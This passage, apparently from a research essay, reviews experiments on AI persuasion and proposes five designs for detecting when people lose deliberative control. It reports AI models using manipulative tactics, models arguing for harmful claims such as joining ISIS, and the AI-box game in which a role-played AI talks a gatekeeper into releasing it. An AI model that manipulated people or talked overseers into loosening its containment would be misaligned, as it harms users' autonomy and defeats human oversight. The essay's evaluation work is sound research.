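Counting tactics is also less reliable in harder cases. The language model that did the counting was about 95 percent accurate on clear examples, but it agreed with human labels on only 57 percent of a harder set. In a small sample of those harder cases, experts and ordinary people agreed no more often than chance. A propensity score therefore depends a good deal on who decides what counts as manipulation.

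Results in India also differed significantly from those in the UK and the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a threshold measured in one country might not hold in another.

### Following a belief turn by turn

Most experiments have participants rate their belief only before and after the conversation, so they can't show when the belief changed. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) introduces PersuasionTrace, a platform that collects a new rating after each of the persuader's messages. The paper analyses 255 conversations between Americans and GPT-5.

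The researchers sorted 84 people by how their ratings changed over time. The ratings of 44 people moved by an average of 4 points. The ratings of the other 40 moved by an average of 44 points, mostly early in the conversation, and then moved part of the way back. The average for all 84 is about 23 points, but few of them may have changed by close to that amount.

The sorting method returns as many groups as the researchers ask for, even if people are spread evenly between the extremes, so finding separate groups doesn't show that persuasion works on some people and hardly at all on others. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that their groups mostly reflect how far people moved overall, and that they need more data to find subtler differences.

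Tracking belief ratings during a conversation could still help detect a loss of control. Suppose a persuader raises someone's rating of a belief from 20 to 90 out of 100 in two messages, and researchers then show that person strong evidence against the belief. If the rating falls, the person can still respond to reasons. If it stays at 90, while the same evidence lowers the ratings of people who reached 90 by reading a good article, this suggests that the persuader weakened the person's ability to respond to reasons. People who rate a belief six times in ten minutes may stick to their earlier answers to stay consistent, so some participants should give only the first and last ratings.

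### Why simulated targets mislead

Experiments can use language models as both persuader and targets, as in xAI's test of Grok. This harms nobody, but simulated people respond differently from real ones in ways that matter a great deal for detecting a loss of deliberative control.

Some simulated targets can be swayed by repetition alone. Moore and colleagues wrote a simple program that repeated one sentence every turn, asserting that the claim under debate was true or false. Two simulated targets built from ordinary language models changed their positions more in response to this program than to GPT-5. In one case, about internet censorship, a target moved by 89 points after the repetition but by less than 1 point after talking to GPT-5.

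The researchers also ranked the program against five leading models. It came first with one of these targets, second with the other, and last with a third target that updated its beliefs by explicit rules of probability. A company that trained its persuader on the wrong target could teach it to repeat itself. The researchers didn't test the program on people, and it probably wouldn't work on them.

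Simulated people also change their minds differently from real people. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), 391 people in the UK read Reddit comments about basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs. Six language models each received a person's traits and initial opinion and tried to predict their final opinion. Real people usually kept their opinions, while the simulated people changed theirs more often but by smaller amounts. The models also failed to predict which comments people would find convincing. A test on simulated people could therefore make persuasion look gradual when it actually has a large effect on a few people.

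Emotional manipulation is another weak point. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) found that language models give less weight to emotional appeals, and more to signs of credibility, than people on an online debating forum do.

Other simulated users are too agreeable. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 real people on everyday tasks and found that AI agents succeeded more often with the simulated ones. Wachowiak and colleagues found that any single model's decisions were too uniform to predict how people would respond. Averaging over several models helped, but many differences remained.

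The persuader can also behave differently with simulated people than with real ones. Gemini used manipulative tactics in 64.5 percent of its replies to simulated people when instructed to manipulate and 22.3 percent when not, both more than twice the rates with real people. Akbulut and colleagues think this is probably because simulated participants behave differently in conversation.

Testing persuaders on a perfectly rational target can mislead researchers about how well they persuade people. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), persuaders chose which facts to reveal to get a target to pick their preferred policy. One target was a bot that responded only to facts relevant to its assigned values. When persuaders had to find out the bot's information and values themselves, OpenAI's o3 did no better than chance, while humans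 did moderately well. With human targets, o3 did better than the human persuaders, though its lead was significant only when persuaders could see what the target knew and wanted.

A company that tested o3 only on the bot might have concluded that o3 was a poor persuader. The bot could still be useful as a comparison, because flattery and repetition can't influence it. If an AI system easily persuades people but not the bot, its influence probably comes from something other than relevant facts.

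### Games against one person

A few people have tested whether persuasion can sway volunteers who are determined to resist it. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, began running the AI-box experiment. One player pretends to be an AI locked inside a computer, and the other plays a gatekeeper who can release it. They exchange typed messages for at least two hours, and the AI player wins only if the gatekeeper voluntarily lets it out.

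Yudkowsky played the AI in two games that year and won both. He had promised the gatekeepers $10 and $20 if he lost. In *Shut up and do the impossible*, he describes three later games with stakes of up to $5,000. He won the first and lost the other two.

Yudkowsky's three wins in five games show that some determined people give in, but they give almost no information about how many would. Even if the gatekeepers had been a random sample, the 95% interval for his success rate would run from about 15 to 95 percent. They weren't, because he chose to play people who believed a box could contain an AI and couldn't imagine being persuaded to open it.

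The rules Yudkowsky later suggested also remove several ordinary protections. Gatekeepers can refuse to release the AI, but they can't leave early or talk to friends. If they ask for a week to think, the AI player can announce that a week has passed. Both players keep the conversation secret, so nobody else can check whether the gatekeeper had good reasons for the decision. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

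One losing gatekeeper, SoundLogic, faced something like the review test. Tuxedage reports the win in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*. When a reader later asked whether SoundLogic still stood by the decision to release the AI, SoundLogic answered, "After a fair bit of thought, I don't." A loss of control might look like this, but this was a game with an imaginary AI and a human persuader.

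A newsletter writer for the prediction market Manifold tried a similar experiment in 2025. The writer set up a market on whether users could persuade the writer to settle it as "yes", promised to try hard to settle it as "no", and gave the users about a 20 percent chance of succeeding. After a month of arguments, jokes and threats, the users won, helped by about $4,000 in donations to charity. The writer may have decided that the donations were worth more than winning a game. The case involved only one person and a decision with almost no consequences, and the persuaders were again human.

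Experiments on larger groups could test control more directly. The five designs below are proposals, but most reuse parts of existing studies.

### Weak reasons from a strong persuader

The first proposal applies the reasons test to AI and human persuaders in the same experiment. Researchers would write 20 strong and 20 weak arguments for the same policy, and have a separate group of unhurried readers confirm which are which. They would then randomly assign each target to an AI system or a human expert, and to either the strong or the weak arguments.

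The table shows some invented results.

| Persuader | Effect with strong reasons | Effect with weak reasons | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 8 pp | 2 pp | 6 pp |
| AI whose targets still weigh reasons | 14 pp | 8 pp | 6 pp |
| AI whose targets have stopped weighing reasons | 14 pp | 13 pp | 1 pp |

The two AI systems would look identical in an ordinary experiment that let them use their best arguments. The experiment includes human experts because participants in a paid study might not think hard about anything. If weak reasons also worked as well as strong ones when the experts gave them, the cause would more likely be the study than AI.

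The main flaw in experiments that assign an AI system a bad argument is that a good persuader can improve it. A system told to argue for closing a swimming pool because the sign outside has faded might claim that the council has neglected the whole building for years. Researchers could forbid additions, but a system that can only copy from a list can't use most of its skill. It would be better to let the system write freely and have other readers judge the reasons in the finished transcripts.

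The experiment could also need a lot of people. Its main result is a difference between two differences, which statisticians call an interaction. With *n* people in each of the four groups and a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error of the interaction is 2 × 20 ÷ √*n*. For an 80 percent chance of detecting an interaction at the usual level of significance, its true size must be about 2.8 standard errors. Detecting an interaction of 2 pp therefore requires

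√*n* = 2.8 × 2 × 20 ÷ 2 = 56

which means about 3,100 people per group, or about 12,500 in total. Detecting an ordinary 2 pp difference between two groups would take only a quarter as many.

| Size of the interaction | People needed |
|---|---|
| 2 pp | 12,500 |
| 4 pp | 3,100 |
| 5 pp | 2,000 |
| 8 pp | 800 |

Half of the 12,500 people would need a human persuader, which would take about 1,460 hours at 14 minutes per conversation. At the £140 an hour that the professional canvassers earned in the comparison with experts, this would cost about £205,000. A complete collapse, like the one in the last row of the invented results, would be much cheaper to detect than a small, early decline, because its interaction is 5 pp and a larger interaction takes fewer people to detect.

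### Paying people to hold out

In the second proposal, researchers would tell each participant before the conversation that they would receive a bonus for declining the persuader's request, such as to sign a petition to rename a street. Researchers would randomly set each participant's bonus at £0, £1, £10 or £50.

If people can refuse when they have enough reason to, the persuader should succeed less often as the bonus for refusing grows. A fall from 60 percent at £0 to 15 percent at £50 would be reassuring. A success rate of about 95 percent at every level would suggest saturation, at least against this kind of resistance. It would also raise concern about deliberative control, because few people have a good reason to give up £50 to rename a street.

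This experiment works only if the request is trivial. If the petition could save a child's life, people might sensibly give up the money, and a flat line would show that the persuader had a good case.

The main flaw is that the payment tests control over actions instead of beliefs. Someone might believe everything the chatbot wrote and still take the £50. That person has kept the ability to refuse, but we don't know whether they formed the belief by weighing reasons.

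Yudkowsky won both games with little money at stake and lost two of the three with higher stakes, which fits the idea that money strengthens resistance. But five games are far too few to show that it does, and the gatekeepers differed in much more than the amount they stood to lose.

### Costlier requests

The third proposal varies how much the target is asked to give up. The researchers would give each person some money, and one person might then be asked to donate 10 pence of it, another £1 and another £10. Each person would get only one request, because someone who has agreed to a small request may find it harder to refuse a larger one.

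Researchers would then compare how quickly agreement falls as the cost rises after a conversation with an AI, a conversation with a human expert and a neutral chat. If the AI persuaded almost as many people to give £10 as 10 pence, while the human experts persuaded far fewer, the people who talked to the AI would no longer seem to be weighing the cost.

Google DeepMind's policy experiments provide rough initial evidence. When Gemini was instructed to manipulate participants, about 40 percent signed a petition supporting its side, but only 15 percent donated any of a bonus worth about £3. Among people who had read flip cards, the figures were 34 and 12 percent. People therefore still seemed to care about the cost, though signing a petition and donating to an unfamiliar organisation also differ in other ways.

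The main flaw is that researchers can only test small costs. If people were just as likely to hand over £10 as 10 pence, that wouldn't show that they would hand over £10,000.

### One protection against stronger persuaders

The fourth proposal is to test one protection, such as a warden or the exercise from *Train Yourself as an LLM*, against persuaders of increasing strength. An odds ratio that stayed steady as success rates neared 100 percent would show saturation, while one that moved towards 1 well before success rates got that high would be an early sign that people's defences were failing.

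The persuaders should differ in strength but as little as possible in style. Researchers could first limit one model to short messages sent slowly, then remove the limit, and finally use a reward model to select the best of 20 possible replies at each turn.

The main flaw is that a persuader's strength is hard to separate completely from its style. A warden might fail against the strongest persuader only because it doesn't recognise one of that persuader's tactics, and a small update to the warden might fix this. Today's persuaders may also be too similar in strength. In the comparison with experts, removing the limits on speed and length added only about 4 percentage points.

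The experiment would need many more participants if researchers waited until persuaders were close to saturation. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a protection with an odds ratio of 0.58, researchers need about 210 people per group if the persuader normally succeeds 50 percent of the time, about 480 if it succeeds 90 percent of the time, and about 4,100 if it succeeds 99 percent of the time. This is a good reason to start the series now, while current systems are near the middle of the curve.

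### Telling people afterwards

The last proposal is to test how people review a real decision. People would decide whether to donate part of a bonus, and the researchers would hold the money for a day, then randomly assign the donors to three groups. The first group would only get a chance to take the money back. The second would also learn whether the persuader was an AI or a human. The third would learn everything, including the persuader's hidden goal, its instructions, and which of its claims were false or misleading.

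Suppose that 10 in 100 donors take their money back when they are only given the chance to, 15 when they also learn who the persuader was, and 45 when they learn everything. The first 10 might have changed their minds anyway, and the next 5 seem to object to the source. The other 30 seem to object to how the persuader won them over, so their decisions would fail the review test. If this last group were much larger for AI than for human persuaders, more of AI's success would come from undermining people's control.

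People might also reverse a sound decision because the explanation makes an ordinary conversation sound sinister. Researchers could check for this by giving the same kind of explanation to people who had talked to an honest persuader.

The more serious flaw is that very thorough influence can pass the test, as it does with the cult recruit. Few reversals are therefore reassuring only if the same persuader is also much less persuasive when it gives weak reasons. The most worrying system would be one that persuades people well with weak reasons and whose targets then approve of its methods.

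### What the five designs can detect

| Design | Expert threshold | Saturation threshold | Control threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong and weak reasons | Yes | Only if nearly everyone agrees | Yes, through the reasons test |
| Payment to hold out | No | Yes | Partly, through the refusal test |
| Costlier requests | Yes | Yes, up to the highest cost tested | Partly |
| One protection, stronger persuaders | No | Yes | Only an early sign |
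| Disclosure and a chance to reverse | Only if it includes human experts | No | Yes, through the review test |

All of these designs work best if control weakens in many people. They could easily miss a system that overrides control in one person in several thousand.

Suppose researchers study 3,000 people and find nobody who lost control. If the true rate is *r*, the chance of seeing no cases is (1 − *r*)^3000, which falls to 5 percent when *r* is about 0.1 percent. The study can therefore rule out rates above about one in a thousand, but not lower ones. One in a thousand of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users would be 800,000 people. Even if all 10,101 people in Google DeepMind's experiments had passed a perfect test of control, the true rate could be as high as 0.03 percent.

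Larger experiments would have limited value because the people most at risk are unlikely to volunteer. To study this group, researchers could compare the chat histories of patients who developed delusions with those of similar people who stayed well. This comparison can't prove that the chatbot caused the delusions, but it could reveal patterns that an experiment with healthy volunteers would never produce.

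### Ethical limits

Researchers can't try to talk participants into harming themselves or anyone else. Google DeepMind therefore had participants choose between invented supplements and invented investment funds, with only small bonuses at stake. Afterwards, participants saw an explanation of the deception and had to pass a quiz on it. King (2026) writes in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that the company is still exploring how to ethically test more serious situations, such as conversations about deeply held beliefs.

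Results from mild requests could overstate or understate how persuasive AI can be. People may give in easily because little is at stake, and resist much harder if a chatbot asks for their savings. But a criminal could use threats, stolen secrets or months of false friendship, which an ethics committee would not allow in an experiment.

Consent is another problem. Telling participants that a chatbot will try to manipulate them also warns them, and a general warning cut AI's effect on political views by about half in Orchinik and Rand's experiment. If researchers say nothing, people can't properly agree to take part. One compromise is to recruit people who have agreed in advance to join studies that may hide their purpose, then tell them everything soon afterwards. Researchers in Zurich did not get consent when they ran persuasive AI accounts on Reddit, and *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal,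 Timm and colleagues, 2025) cites the severe ethical concerns that followed.

Kowal and colleagues measured only whether a model tries to persuade. They gave ten models 600 claims to argue for, from harmless facts to support for mass murder, with another model playing the listener. Most of the models often tried to persuade the listener of even the clearly harmful claims. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, followed an instruction to persuade a simulated user to join ISIS. This method can cover topics that no experiment with people could, but it can't show whether anyone would be convinced. The models tested are also old now, and newer ones may refuse more often.

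### Drawing out a model's full ability

A model can also look harmless because the test didn't bring out what it can do, which researchers call under-elicitation. This may explain Google DeepMind's health results. Given only the hidden goal, Gemini did no better than flip cards at getting people to switch supplements. The researchers suspect that its safety training on health made it stick closely to its instructions and become less engaging. Without that training, the result might be very different.

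The prompt can matter just as much. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, asking GPT-5 to use information nearly halved its persuasive effect. A researcher who tried only that prompt would have badly underestimated how persuasive the model can be.

Researchers should try several prompts, use a version of the model that doesn't refuse, and use a reward model to choose among its replies. They should then retest the most successful combination on new people. If they instead report the highest score from ten prompts, part of that score will be luck.

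### Setting a warning line

A warning is useful only if it comes before people have lost control. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds apply this idea to persuasive effect. A similar threshold for deliberative control could use the difference in how much strong and weak reasons persuade people, which should shrink as people stop weighing what they hear.

Suppose a company decides that a difference of 1 percentage point (pp) or less means control is largely lost. The largest drop it has seen from one model to the next is 1.5 pp, and its test has a margin of error of 1 pp. It should set the warning line at 1 + 1.5 + 1 = 3.5 pp, so that the next model is unlikely to cross the threshold unnoticed.

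Smaller tests need an earlier warning line. About 3,100 people per group give a margin of 1 pp, while 350 give a margin of about 3 pp, which would move the warning line to 5.5 pp. If people normally show a difference of about 6 pp, the company would get constant false alarms and might learn to ignore them.

This approach fails if control collapses suddenly between one model and the next. Companies could reduce the risk by testing versions of a model during training instead of waiting for the finished one. They should also study heavy users and isolated people separately, since these groups may lose control long before the average across all users changes.

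A company should publish its warning threshold before it sees the results. Otherwise, if it has a product ready for release, it will be tempted to decide that the threshold was too cautious.
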